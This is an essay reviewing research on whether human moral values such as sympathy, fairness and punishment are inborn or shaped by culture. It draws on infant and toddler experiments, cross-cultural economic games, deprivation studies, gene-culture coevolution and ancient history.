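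The researchers argued, in a passage quoted by the science journalist Jason Goldman, that these choices had a "crucial component of genuine moral judgements" because neither block had done anything to the infants themselves. Even so, an entirely selfish baby would also have reason to choose the helper, since someone who helps others is more likely to be useful. Hamlin and colleagues themselves note that all social animals benefit from being able to tell who may help them and who may harm them. So the choice may show whom the baby wants nearby, but not whether the baby cares what happens to the Climber. A recent paper, *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, explores another possibility, that babies take helping as a sign that two characters are close, not that one of them is kind.

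Other laboratories had trouble repeating the result. In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012) pointed out that the Climber bounced when it reached the top, and that babies might like whichever block they had seen next to the bouncing. When the Climber bounced at the bottom instead, infants preferred the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the eyes of the Climber in Scarf's study rolled freely, so babies couldn't tell that it wanted to go up. She later found the preference for the helper without any bouncing, as long as the Climber looked uphill. But in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) tried again with detailed advice from Hamlin, and only 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper.

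The largest attempt came from ManyBabies, a group of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca and colleagues (2025) tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories on five continents, and included 567 in the analysis. Among infants who watched the Climber, 49.34% preferred the helper. Among those who watched a lifeless object, 55.85% preferred the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

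It's unclear why the results differ so much. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) look back on the consortium's first decade and say they can't tell whether the preference is missing, the hill play failed to bring it out, or something else interfered, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. All 37 laboratories used the same play, so if babies found it confusing, testing more of them would not have helped. Lucca and colleagues also suggest that the preference may develop later than ten months, though Schlingloff and colleagues tested infants over a year old. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 2007 counts, but small experiments that fail often stay unpublished, so published results from small experiments tend to exaggerate effects.

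*Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis combining the results of many studies, found a stronger average preference, with 64% of children choosing characters who help, comfort or share fairly. It covers 4,036 children up to 32 months old, including some from unpublished studies. Larger studies found smaller effects, so the true average may be lower. If 64% were the true rate for the hill play, Lucca and colleagues would almost never have got 49% with as many infants as they tested.

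*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) found a strong preference for helpers with a different play. A bear drops its ball, and one rabbit rolls it back while another runs off with it. The infants watched on a screen at home and then saw the two rabbits side by side, and 22 of 24 looked longer at the helpful one. The researchers then had one rabbit behave as usual four times and out of character once. This time 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the kinder rabbit, although one of the planned analyses still found a preference. The infants also didn't look reliably longer when the rabbit changed its behaviour. When the out-of-character act came first, the researchers found no preference. If babies' judgements are this fragile, they can't be much use for judging someone who is kind on most days but not all.

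The youngest participants so far were five days old. *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, 2025) reports three experiments in which newborns saw two looping videos side by side. In one, a character approached or helped another, and in the other it avoided or hindered them. The newborns looked longer at the friendlier video, but only when the characters were interacting. The team tested 90 newborns, according to UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts—even to a five-day-old baby*. If others can repeat the result, teaching can't explain it, because five days is too short to learn morals. But these babies only looked at a screen, and people look longer at many things they don't value.

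### Toddlers who help, and whom they favour

Older children can help another person, which is better evidence of concern than a preference for one puppet. Warneken and Tomasello, in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (2006), tested 24 children aged 18 months. In one task, an experimenter dropped a clothes peg while hanging up washing and reached for it without success. In another, he walked into the closed doors of a cabinet with his arms full of magazines. He looked only at the object for ten seconds, then at the child as well, and then named the problem, but he never asked for help and gave no praise or reward. Twenty-two of the 24 children helped at least once, and 84% of the help came within the first ten seconds, before he had looked at them. When he instead threw the peg down on purpose, as a control, the children seldom gave it back.

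The toddlers might have wanted to please him or to join in. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello tried to test this in *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped* (2012). Two-year-olds watched an adult who needed something while the researchers measured the children's pupils, which widen with arousal. The pupils narrowed about as much when somebody else helped the adult as when the children did, and stayed wide when nobody helped. A child who mainly wanted credit should have been less satisfied when somebody else helped, so the children's motive looks more like sympathy.

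Toddlers may help without having much sympathy. Picking up a peg takes a toddler only a few steps, and some toddlers enjoy the walk, so even a tiny *w*, the weight a person gives to someone else's payoff, would be enough to make them help. We can therefore infer very little about what they would do if helping required a large sacrifice.

An 18-month-old has also spent a year and a half with people who hand her things and thank her when she hands them back. *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* describes lab experiments and fieldwork which indicate that young children around the world are eager to help with adults' chores. It also cites evidence that children tend to help more, both at the time and later, if caregivers encourage and praise them early in the second year. The introduction to *When revealed after the fact, selfish intentions undermine prosocial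 actions in 5-year-olds* says that children need less and less adult support to help as that year goes on. This evidence doesn't show that adults create the motive to help. In a later experiment, Warneken and Tomasello found that 20-month-olds who had received a toy for helping went on to help less than those who had received nothing, which would be odd if they had helped only for what they could get. It seems most likely that children have some inclination to help and that adults strengthen it, much as Mencius thought.

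Even early on, though, children show more goodwill to some people than to others. Kinzler, Dupoux and Spelke, in *The native language of social cognition* (2007), showed ten-month-olds in Boston and Paris films of two women, one speaking English and the other French. Each woman then silently held out a toy, and real copies of the toys appeared in front of the infant. The infants tended to take the toy offered by the woman who had spoken their language. By age five, American children preferred to be friends with children who had a native accent.

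In *Not Like Me = Bad* (2013), Hamlin, Mahajan and colleagues had infants of nine and fourteen months choose between crackers and green beans, then introduced one puppet that shared their taste and another that had the opposite taste. The infants preferred characters who helped the similar puppet, but when the dissimilar puppet lost its ball, they preferred the character who took it away. The method is close to that of the hill experiment, so the same doubts apply. If the result holds, the earlier finding that babies like helpers needs a correction, since they would like them only when the help goes to a puppet that shares their taste.

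Infants may learn who belongs to their group without being taught. Kelly and colleagues reported in 2005 that three-month-olds in England looked longer at faces of their own race, but newborns did not. Bar-Haim, Ziv and colleagues, in *Nature and Nurture in Own-Race Face Processing* (2006), found the same preference in white three-month-olds in Israel and black three-month-olds in Ethiopia. Babies of Ethiopian immigrants in Israel, who saw people of both races every day, had no preference. So a preference for familiar people may be innate, but changing whom a baby meets can change whom she prefers.

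### How sharing comes to differ between societies

Fairness is a harder test than helping, because someone usually has to give something up. Surian, Parise and Geraci (2025) review experiments on how infants react when somebody divides things up in *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants*. They propose that infants have a core concept of justice with four parts. They find some evidence for three of them, including impartiality and a sense of obligation, but don't claim the same for the fourth, which concerns conflicting claims.

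Experience may matter here too. In *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions*, Zeng, Gill and Sommerville (2026) found that children aged 12 to 24 months expected someone who had protected a victim to share fairly afterwards. The children expected an aggressor to be unfair in one experiment but had no clear expectation in a second. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also found that these expectations were related to the children's social contact.

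In *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies* (2013), House, Silk and colleagues studied whether children are fair when it means getting less themselves. They tested 326 children aged 3 to 14 and 120 adults in six societies, including Aka foragers in central Africa, Himba herders in Namibia, islanders in Fiji and city-dwellers in Los Angeles. In one game, a child could take two treats and leave another child with none, or take one and leave one. In all six societies, children became less generous in this game as they approached middle childhood. After that, their choices diverged between societies as older children moved towards what adults in their own society did. When children could be generous without giving up a treat, they grew steadily more generous with age in all six societies, with little difference between them.

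The results of the two games fit the arithmetic of sympathy quite well. In one game, the child has to give up a treat to share. If a second treat is worth as much to her as the first, keeping both is worth 2 and sharing is worth 1 + *w*, so sympathy alone will make her share only if *w* is at least 1, meaning that she cares about the other child as much as about herself. In the other game she loses nothing by sharing, so any sympathy is enough. Children everywhere seem to have enough sympathy to share when they lose nothing, but when they have to give up a treat they follow their society, much as the critic of Wentworth's post would expect. However, in some societies the adults whom the children came to resemble were not very generous. This may count against the critic's view, because it shows that growing up among strong norms does not make a child generous if the norms don't require it.

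In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (2015), Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues tested whether children object to getting less than another child and whether they object to getting more. They studied 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. The two children sat facing each other across a device with trays of sweets. One child decided whether to pull a green handle to deliver the sweets to both, or a red handle to tip them into a bowl that neither child got. When the deciding child would get one sweet and the other child four, children in all seven societies had begun to refuse by middle childhood. When the deciding child would get four and the other child one, refusals became common only in Canada, the United States and Uganda, and only among older children.

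Sympathy can't explain why a child refuses either unequal split, since refusing leaves both children with nothing. A child who refuses one sweet so that another child won't get four is acting out of envy or a sense that she is being cheated, and children seem to need no particular culture to develop either motive. A child who gives up four sweets because the other child would get only one is following a fairness norm, or wants the other child to think she is. This second kind of refusal appears in some places and not in others, so it probably depends on culture. If so, people who grow up with little teaching are most likely to develop the part of fairness that protects themselves.

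In *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (2020), House, Kanngiesser and colleagues studied why sharing differs between societies. They worked in eight societies and told some of the children beforehand which choice was the right one. Younger children mostly paid little attention, but in middle childhood children in every society became more responsive to the message, and sharing began to differ between societies at the same age. Among adults, generosity followed what other members of their society judged to be correct. So readiness to pick up norms appears to develop in much the same way everywhere, even though the norms differ. This readiness may be as much a part of human nature as pity is, and it leads children to care about things they were not born caring about.

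### A boy from the woods and the institutions of Bucharest

These children all had families, but a few others have grown up without one, and people have long hoped to learn about human nature from them. In January 1800, a boy of about twelve came out of the woods near Saint-Sernin in southern France. He couldn't speak, and he seemed to have lived alone for years on acorns, roots and whatever he could steal. Jean Itard, a young doctor at the institute for deaf children in Paris, named him Victor and spent about five years trying to educate him, while a housekeeper, Madame Guérin, looked after him.

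Itard's reports of 1801 and 1806 describe Victor, a boy who was at first indifferent to nearly everything except food. He ignored a pistol shot behind him but turned at the sound of a cracking walnut. Itard considered him evidence against admirers of natural man, such as Rousseau, and concluded that people owe their moral superiority to civilization. Victor later grew fond of people, though. One of his jobs was to lay the table, and on the day Madame Guérin's husband died, Victor set the husband's place as usual. When he saw her burst into tears, he took the setting away and never laid it again.

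Itard also tested whether Victor had a sense of justice. Victor generally accepted punishment for his mistakes. One day, after Victor had done his lessons well, Itard dragged him towards the closet he usually shut him in. Victor fought back and bit Itard's hand. Itard was delighted, because he thought the bite proved that the boy could tell justice from injustice. But by then Victor had spent years learning that good work brought rewards, so he may just have been angry that the usual rule had failed. An untaught sense of justice would have looked much the same, so we can't tell from this test whether Victor had one.

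Victor's case is also hard to interpret because nobody knows how long he had been alone or who had looked after him before. He had a scar on his throat, so someone may have tried to kill him. The psychiatrist Philippe Pinel thought that he had been mentally disabled from birth, and some modern psychologists suspect autism. His family may have abandoned him because he was already unusual. If so, his indifference to people could have caused his isolation rather than resulted from it.

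The Bucharest Early Intervention Project addresses this last problem. Charles Zeanah, Charles Nelson and Nathan Fox began it around 2000, when Romania still kept thousands of abandoned children in large institutions. A caregiver there might look after a dozen or more children on a fixed timetable and rarely respond to any of them individually. The researchers chose 136 children aged 6 to 31 months and randomly assigned half to foster families, whom they recruited and supported themselves because Bucharest had almost no foster care. The other half received the usual care, though many later moved to families too. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the two groups are unlikely to come from differences that existed beforehand.

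In *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits Following Early Deprivation in Boys* (2015), Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure callous and unemotional traits in the children at about age twelve. These traits include a lack of guilt and little concern for other people's feelings. Children who had ever lived in an institution scored higher on average than children from the same city who never had. Boys assigned to foster care scored lower than boys assigned to the usual care, but foster care made no measurable difference to the girls. Among the boys, the improvement was linked to how caregivers had responded when the child was upset, not to how warm they were in general.

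This result is some of the best evidence that concern for others depends on how a child grows up, but it appeared in only one sex and needs confirmation. It fits Mencius better than Xunzi, because comforting a crying boy is more like nurturing a good tendency than correcting a bad one. Xunzi could reply that foster parents also scold, tell stories and insist on sharing, and that the experiment can't separate the effects of these from the effects of comfort.

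It also can't separate culture from anything else the children lacked. Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues reported in *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (2007) that, at three and a half, the children assigned to foster care scored about 86 on a test of mental development, while the others scored about 77. Foster children also caught up in height and weight, and many more of them became securely attached to a caregiver. So the institutions had damaged thinking, growth and attachment as well as concern for others. Victor had missed out on food and language as well as lessons in manners. The Bucharest children had plenty of culture, including timetables, rules and the Romanian language, but very little care. To isolate culture, researchers would need children with devoted and talkative parents who never showed approval or disapproval of anything. No parent could do this, because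 picking up a crying child and ignoring one both teach the child something about how people treat each other.

### Geertz and the unfinished animal

Perhaps the experiment is impossible because human values don't exist without culture. The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz argued in *The Impact of the Concept of Culture on the Concept of Man* (1966) that human nature does not exist independently of culture. He rejected the idea that one could peel off a person's customs to reach their psychology, and then peel off their psychology to reach their biology. He wrote that people without culture would be "unworkable monstrosities", not noble or cunning savages, and would have few useful instincts, few recognizable feelings and no intellect.

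One of his reasons was historical. Our ancestors were using tools long before their brains reached modern size, so people who were better at learning from others had an advantage, and the brain evolved to rely on what others could teach it. Scholars had often assumed instead that the human body finished evolving before culture began. His other reason was about what people need in order to act. A beaver needs little more than its genes and the right materials to build a dam, but a human builder also needs plans, techniques and some idea of what the dam is for. People have to know more than their genes provide in order to live, and culture supplies the rest, though some of what it supplies is false.

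Geertz went further than Schwitzgebel, since he thought an isolated child's nature would be unfinished and not just damaged. The results of House and colleagues support him. If children everywhere develop a readiness to adopt the norms around them, a child who met no norms would have no way to use that readiness, just as a child who never heard a language could not use a gift for learning one.

The question may still be meaningful. Every child has to hear or see a language to learn it, but linguists can study what children bring to the task by comparing those who grow up with different languages. Psychologists have studied sharing in the same way. They found that children in every society studied come to refuse one sweet when another child would get four, but only some refuse four when the other child would get one. Geertz also seems to underestimate how much is present early in life. The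 eighteen-month-olds who picked up a stranger's clothes pegs had absorbed some culture, but it's hard to believe that their families had taught all of them to do this.

Geertz does rule out the inborn reading of unprocessed values, at least if it means a complete value system that someone could live by. Infants are born with drives, perhaps including some sympathy and favouritism, but with nothing that would determine how much to give up for a stranger. He doesn't rule out the felt and endorsed readings, because they concern adults who already have a culture and can ask about one piece of it at a time. For example, the hotel clerk can ask whether she would still return the wallet if her grandmother had never mentioned thieves, though she can't ask what she would do if she had no culture.

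Wentworth's complaint that culture distorts values can make sense even if those values don't exist without culture, as Geertz could be used to argue, because an unfinished thing can still turn out badly. A girl's foot needs years of walking to develop properly, and people can confidently say that foot-binding deformed it because they know what feet are for and how much the binding hurt. It is harder to say when a child's sympathy has developed properly, and the norms of her society usually shape both the child and people's answer to that question.

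## Fairness towards strangers in societies of different kinds

Researchers can't study adults who grew up without a culture, but they can compare adults who grew up in very different ones. If people everywhere treated strangers about equally well, upbringing would seem to matter little. Since the 1990s, anthropologists and economists have made this comparison using simple games played for real money, and have found large differences.

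### Three games

Suppose an experimenter puts up $100 for players who don't know who the others are and who play only once. In the dictator game, Ana decides how to split the money with Ben, who has no say. If she gives him $30, she keeps $70.

In the ultimatum game, Ana proposes how to split $100 with Ben, who can accept or reject her offer. If she offers $20 and he accepts, she keeps $80. If he rejects it, neither gets anything. If both cared only about money, Ben would accept any offer above zero, and Ana, expecting this, would offer the smallest amount allowed.

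The third-party punishment game adds Carla, who receives $50. Ana gives Ben $10 and keeps $90. Carla can then pay $10 of her own money to make Ana lose $30. If she does, Ana goes home with $60 and Carla with $40, while Ben still has only $10.

Sympathy explains these choices only in part. As with the child who had to give up a treat, it won't by itself make Ana share unless *w*, the weight she gives to the other person's payoff, is at least 1. (It could explain some giving at a lower *w* if her seventieth dollar matters less to her than his first matters to him.) Sympathy for Ana also gives Carla a reason not to punish her. Carla loses $10 by punishing Ana, and if her *w* towards Ana is 0.3, Ana's $30 loss bothers her as much as losing another $9 herself. She will punish Ana only if doing so feels worth more than $19, because she is angry or has internalized a norm against stinginess.

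### From the Machiguenga to fifteen societies

Until 1996, nearly all players of the ultimatum game had been university students, who typically offer 40% to 45% of the money. Then the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran it with the Machiguenga, who clear and plant small gardens in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered 26% on average. When he repeated the procedure with graduate students in Los Angeles, they offered 48%.

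Twelve fieldworkers then took the games to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, gardeners, herders and farmers. *In search of Homo economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported the first results, and *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) gave a full account. In all, 564 pairs played the ultimatum game, for stakes worth at least a day's local wages. Mean offers ranged from about 25% of the stake among the Quichua of Ecuador to about 57% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. No society's members behaved as if they cared only about money and expected everyone else to do the same.

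Responders differed too. More than three quarters of Machiguenga offers were below 30%, but responders rejected only one. The Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, turned down 9 of the 21 offers of 20% or less.

Players often seemed to treat the stake like goods they shared or received in everyday life. When a Lamalera crew lands a whale, someone divides it into fixed shares. The fieldworker used packs of cigarettes instead of money so that the game wouldn't look like gambling, and 63% of the proposers split them equally. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes offered more than half, and responders often refused. In their villages, accepting a large gift puts a person in debt to the giver, who may demand repayment at an awkward time.

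A second round of fieldwork kept five of the societies, replaced the other ten and set the stake at one day's wage everywhere. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) reports on punishment among 1,762 adults in this round. In every population, people punished more as offers fell towards zero, but the share who punished varied widely. About 28% of the Tsimane of Bolivia and of the Hadza would pay to punish someone who gave nothing to a third person, compared with over 90% of the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. People also gave more in the dictator game in societies where punishment was more common.

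### Markets, religion and village size

Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, looked at three features of the societies that might explain the differences in generosity. Their study had 2,148 participants. They measured market trade by the share of a household's calories that it bought instead of growing, hunting or fishing. This share was zero among the Hadza and 100% in Missouri and in Accra, the capital of Ghana. They also recorded whether each person practised Islam or Christianity, which they called world religions, and how many people lived in the community.

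Mean offers ranged across societies from 26% to 47% in the dictator game, 25% to 51% in the ultimatum game and 20% to 43% in the third-party game. Where people bought a share of their calories that was 20 percentage points higher, they offered about 2 to 3.4 points more. Followers of a world religion offered about 6 points more in the dictator game and 10 more in the ultimatum game, but hardly any more in the third-party game. People in larger communities punished low offers more. In the researchers' statistical model, the most common response in a community of 50 was to accept any offer, while in a community of 5,000 it was to punish any offer below an equal split.

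The researchers think these patterns come from norms that developed as societies grew. People in a small band know each other and remember who cheated. In a town they often deal with someone they will never meet again, so trade goes better if most people have learned to be fair to strangers and are willing to punish those who aren't. The researchers oppose the view that people are fair to strangers because they mistakenly apply instincts suited to relatives and neighbours. Such instincts should lead to much the same behaviour everywhere, so the large differences between societies count against this view, at least as a complete explanation.

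The link between trade and offers remained when the researchers allowed for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size, community size and continent. The link between religion and offers disappeared when they allowed for continent, because few participants lacked a world religion and those few lived in a handful of places. The researchers therefore call the link with religion tentative.

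Even the result for trade doesn't show that markets make people fair. Fair dealing may attract traders, or a road may bring shops, missionaries and schools to a village at the same time. Henrich and colleagues wrote in 2005 that they had "no way of knowing the direction of causality". Their data from that round also fit badly with the idea that people learn fairness from their own buying and selling. Wage workers offered no more than their neighbours in six of the societies where researchers checked, though they did offer more among the Orma, who herd cattle in Kenya. Age, sex, wealth and schooling predicted little either. The group a person belonged to predicted offers best. The Achuar and Quichua of one Ecuadorian settlement marry each other, and the researchers paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same pool of responders. The Achuar offered 43% and the Quichua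 25%.

That result makes it very unlikely that the differences are inborn, and it supports the critic of Wentworth's post who thought that decency towards strangers depends on what a society teaches. However, a society with little trade can still have a lot of culture. The Hadza have strong norms about sharing meat with people in the same camp. A low offer from a Hadza player may come from a culture with no rule about anonymous strangers, and is weak evidence of what someone without any culture would do.

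### Do the games measure how people live?

Some players may have misunderstood the games. The fieldworkers explained the games in the local language and tested players beforehand, and in the second round each player had to answer at least two test questions in a row correctly. Among the Mapuche, who farm in Chile, how well players understood the game did not predict their offers. Hadza women who learned the game faster offered more, but they may also have differed in other ways, such as living in larger camps. Misunderstanding probably explains some odd choices, but it would have to follow tribal membership very closely to explain why the Achuar and Quichua differed.

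Players may also have doubted that their choices were secret, or wanted to please a researcher they knew. Either would normally raise offers, but people in most of the small-scale societies offered less than students do.

It is less clear whether the games measure a lasting trait. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* cites evidence that people's choices in such games are only moderately stable. In one study, the correlation between the same people's choices six weeks apart was about 0.6, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. In another, it was 0.36 after 124 days. The games are therefore poor tests of whether a particular person is generous. Averages over a whole society are steadier because individual changes partly cancel out, and the Au, Hadza and Tsimane behaved much the same in both rounds of fieldwork.

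The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby objected to the games' anonymity. In remarks quoted by The Psychologist, he said that everyone knew everyone in ancestral societies, so people would rarely or never have punished each other anonymously and could not have evolved to deal with it. This is a good objection to treating the games as a direct view of human nature. Henrich and colleagues largely agree, and wrote in 2010 that the games mostly measure the norms people have learned for dealing with strangers, combined with evolved psychology.

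In *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues used anthropologists' descriptions of 60 mostly nonindustrial societies instead of games. They coded 3,961 passages and estimated that people punished on behalf of others in about 94% of the societies. The Mbuti of the Congo Basin, for example, used ridicule and ostracism. Community size made no clear difference after the researchers allowed for other features of the societies. This seems to conflict with the finding that people in the smallest communities hardly punish in games. Both could be true if members of a small band readily punish someone who wrongs a neighbour, but see no reason to give up a tenth of a day's wage to punish an unknown person over an experimenter's money.

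Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues (2010), in *The 'spiteful' origins of human cooperation*, found that people in smaller societies gave less in the dictator game but were just as ready to punish someone who short-changed them in the ultimatum game. This resembles the finding that children in every society studied came to refuse one sweet when another child would get four. Standing up for oneself seems to need less cultural support than being fair to others. However, the 2010 analysis of village size, which drew on the same fieldwork, found less of this kind of punishment in small villages.

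### Newer studies

A much larger experiment, *Homo cooperans* (2026), covered 101,123 people in 125 countries. Each participant chose whether to cooperate with one other person, and about two thirds did. According to The Optimist Daily's *Today's Solutions* (2026), the other person was an anonymous stranger from the same country, cooperating could cost money, and 69% of participants cooperated, though participants had expected only 47% to. The people who guessed wrongly about lost wallets had also underestimated others. Cooperation depended on what participants thought the other person would do, what they thought people ought to do, and their own preferences. How much each of these mattered varied between countries, in ways associated with their history and culture.

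A national sample includes very few people who live like the Hadza, so high cooperation in 125 countries is compatible with low offers in a foraging camp. Researchers also disagree about how much countries differ. Catherine Molho told PsyPost that the evidence for differences in generosity towards strangers was mixed, and she and her colleagues wondered whether societies reach similar generosity in different ways. In *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries*, Molho, Soraperra and colleagues had 7,978 people play dictator games. They varied guilt by changing what players knew about the consequences of their choices, and shame by changing whether anyone could observe them. They found that guilt made people more generous. Someone who feels guilty when nobody is watching has probably internalized a norm, or feels sympathy, and isn't just protecting a reputation.

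Players also care which stranger they are dealing with. Clemens, Orifici and colleagues tested how people in 25 countries shared with people from other countries (*Cross-national social preferences across 25 nations*). Participants shared more with people they considered similar to themselves, the University of Cologne reported in 2025. Infants who preferred puppets that shared their taste in food may have shown an early form of the same tendency.

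### How punishment could change inherited temperament

According to the theory of gene-culture coevolution, culture and human nature have altered each other, so they aren't entirely separate influences on how people behave. For example, most adult mammals can't digest milk well, but where people kept dairy animals for thousands of years, those who could digest it left more descendants, and the genes for this ability became common.

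Norms could do the same to temperament. Suppose the members of a group learn from each other that hunters must share meat, and begin to punish those who don't. Someone who grabs food in a temper loses allies, a possible spouse or even his life, so he leaves fewer surviving children than his calmer neighbours. If his temper is partly inherited, it becomes a little rarer in the next generation. People who are quick to learn what others will punish do better, and as they become more common, the group can maintain more norms with less effort. Henrich and colleagues described this in 2006 as selection for people who are disposed to punish, to expect punishment and to avoid it by learning local norms.

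Some invented numbers illustrate how fast this might go. Suppose 20% of a population has an inherited short temper, and punishment leaves them with 5% fewer surviving children than everyone else. The ratio of short-tempered to calm people starts at 0.25 and is multiplied by 0.95 in each generation. After 50 generations, or somewhat over a thousand years, roughly 2% of people are short-tempered. If punishment leaves them with only 1% fewer surviving children, about 13% are still short-tempered by then. Real temperament would change more slowly, because it depends on many genes and on upbringing.

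The games are weak evidence for this theory. Henrich and colleagues found that people give more in societies where they punish more, which the theory predicts. But people would also give more there if they had only learned that stinginess gets them into trouble, with no change in anyone's genes. The theory better explains traits that all the societies share, such as how readily children pick up whatever norms surround them.

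### Wrangham's self-domestication hypothesis

Richard Wrangham, a primatologist at Harvard, has proposed a rather grim version of this process. In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), he asks how humans can be so gentle in daily life and also so good at organized killing. He answers by distinguishing two kinds of aggression. Reactive aggression is a heated response to a threat or insult, as when a man punches someone who has spilled his drink. Proactive aggression is planned and often calm, as in an ambush or an execution. He argues that humans have unusually little reactive aggression and a great deal of proactive aggression.

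In his account, language made the change possible. A violent man could once dominate a group because nobody could safely fight him alone. When the others could plan in secret, they could kill him together at little risk to themselves. Groups killed bullies this way for perhaps 300,000 years, and reactive aggression declined, so that humans in effect tamed themselves as they later tamed wolves and wild cattle.

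Part of the evidence is a 2006 estimate by Wrangham and two colleagues that chimpanzees attack members of their own group at least a hundred times as often as people in small-scale societies do, although the two species die in fights between groups at similar rates. Bones provide more evidence, because human faces and brow ridges shrank over this period, and domesticated animals also tend to have shorter faces and smaller teeth than their wild ancestors. In an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began in 1959, researchers bred foxes only for tameness, and some of the descendants also had floppy ears and white patches, which suggested that such features come with a tamer temperament.

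Critics have attacked this last step. Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that Belyaev's foxes came from Canadian fur farms, where people had already bred them for decades, and that some had white patches before the experiment began. They doubt that domesticated animals share a single set of traits. Human faces may have shrunk for other reasons, such as softer, cooked food. The anthropologist Brian Hare accepts that humans domesticated themselves, but thinks this happened because friendlier people cooperated and communicated better and so had more children.

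It's also uncertain how often people executed bullies. Garfield and colleagues describe killings without courts among the Copper Inuit of the Arctic, who chose an avenger after a homicide, and among the Ona of Tierra del Fuego, who killed dangerous offenders on behalf of the community. They also note that many anthropologists have considered such punishment uncommon in small societies. Rare executions might still have been enough, because in the simple calculation above, a disadvantage of only 0.1% would almost eliminate a trait over 10,000 generations, roughly the period Wrangham has in mind. But this only shows that the process could have worked. We can't determine from fossils whether a man with a heavy brow died because his neighbours had agreed to kill him.

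### Old culture in inherited feelings

If either theory is even partly right, earlier cultures influenced which temperaments survived, so a baby's temperament may already reflect what her ancestors praised and punished. This is a further problem for the inborn reading of unprocessed values, because taking away the culture around her would not recover a nature that culture had never touched. Xunzi excluded ritual from human nature because people have to learn it. But if groups enforced something like his rituals for long enough, some of the feelings that support them, such as shame or a reluctance to grab, could have become inborn.

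This needn't apply to every feeling. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online companion to a book about the dangers of AI, suggests that people wince at another's pain because our ancestors predicted each other's behaviour by imagining themselves in the other's place, and the imagined pain leaked into their own feelings. It suggests that this may have begun before there were primates. If so, the alarm that Mencius expected people to feel on seeing a child near a well could be older than any moral teaching, even if later norms affected how strong it is or whom people feel it for.

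A long history of punishment selects for whatever keeps a person out of trouble with the group, so the resulting feelings are not necessarily good. It would have favoured restraint in a group that punished men for stealing from each other, but also willingness to join a raid in a group that punished men for refusing.

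## Conquest, slavery, infant exposure and human sacrifice

The commenter who told Wentworth that people are nasty by default cited wars of conquest, slavery, and the disposal of orphans before Christians built orphanages. Much of this history is accurate, but most of the people involved had received a lot of moral teaching.

### Glory in war

Ashurnasirpal II, who ruled Assyria in the ninth century BCE, covered his palace in what is now northern Iraq with accounts of his campaigns. He boasts of flaying rebel leaders, spreading their skins over a city wall and burning captives alive. He also says he fought at the command of the god Ashur, and Assyrian coronation texts included a command to kings to extend their land. Conquest made him rich, but his religion also taught him that it was his duty. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* (Basava,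 2025) describes a similar belief in ancient Egypt. Egyptians saw foreigners as barbarians rebelling against the order the pharaoh upheld, so they could regard an invasion as law enforcement.

Polybius, a Greek historian who lived in Rome in the second century BCE, wrote that no Roman could hold political office before serving in ten yearly campaigns. A victorious general might lead his captives and loot through the city in a triumph. The historian William Harris argued in 1979 that the desire for glory and profit did much to drive Roman expansion. Arthur Eckstein replied in 2006 that Rome's neighbours were just as warlike, and that a state in that region had to fight or be destroyed. Eckstein's account is close to Hobbes's view that distrust was enough to cause war. Both historians could be right, since people who often have to fight for survival have a reason to teach their sons to love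 fighting.

Some Romans objected to particular wars. In 55 BCE Julius Caesar detained the envoys of two Germanic tribes, attacked their camp, and sent his cavalry after the women and children. The Senate voted twenty days of thanksgiving for that year's campaigns, but Cato the Younger proposed handing Caesar over to the Germans. According to Plutarch, Cato complained that Caesar had broken a truce and might bring the gods' anger on Rome. This objection concerns rules and the safety of Romans, so we can't tell much from it about whether Cato pitied the dead.

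Basava also reviews a study of eastern Africa by Carol Ember and colleagues, who found that state societies connected military glory with torture and the killing of non-combatants, while stateless societies did not. If so, states teach this kind of glory. However, most of the states anthropologists had recorded were autocratic, so the result may not apply to states in general.

### Greek and Roman slavery

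Different historians estimate that slaves made up between 15% and 35% of the population of Roman Italy around the time of Augustus. Aristotle had defended slavery in his *Politics* by claiming that some people can't deliberate for themselves and are better off with a master. He was arguing against other Greeks who said that slavery rested only on force and convention. One of them, the orator Alcidamas, said that nature had made nobody a slave.

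Roman lawyers came to agree with Alcidamas. The jurist Florentinus defined slavery as an institution of the law common to all peoples, which puts one person under another's ownership "contrary to nature". Law students under the emperor Justinian still learned this definition in the sixth century, when slavery remained legal. The lawyers used "nature" to mean a condition in which everyone was free, and were not claiming that slave-owners had to overcome any natural reluctance.

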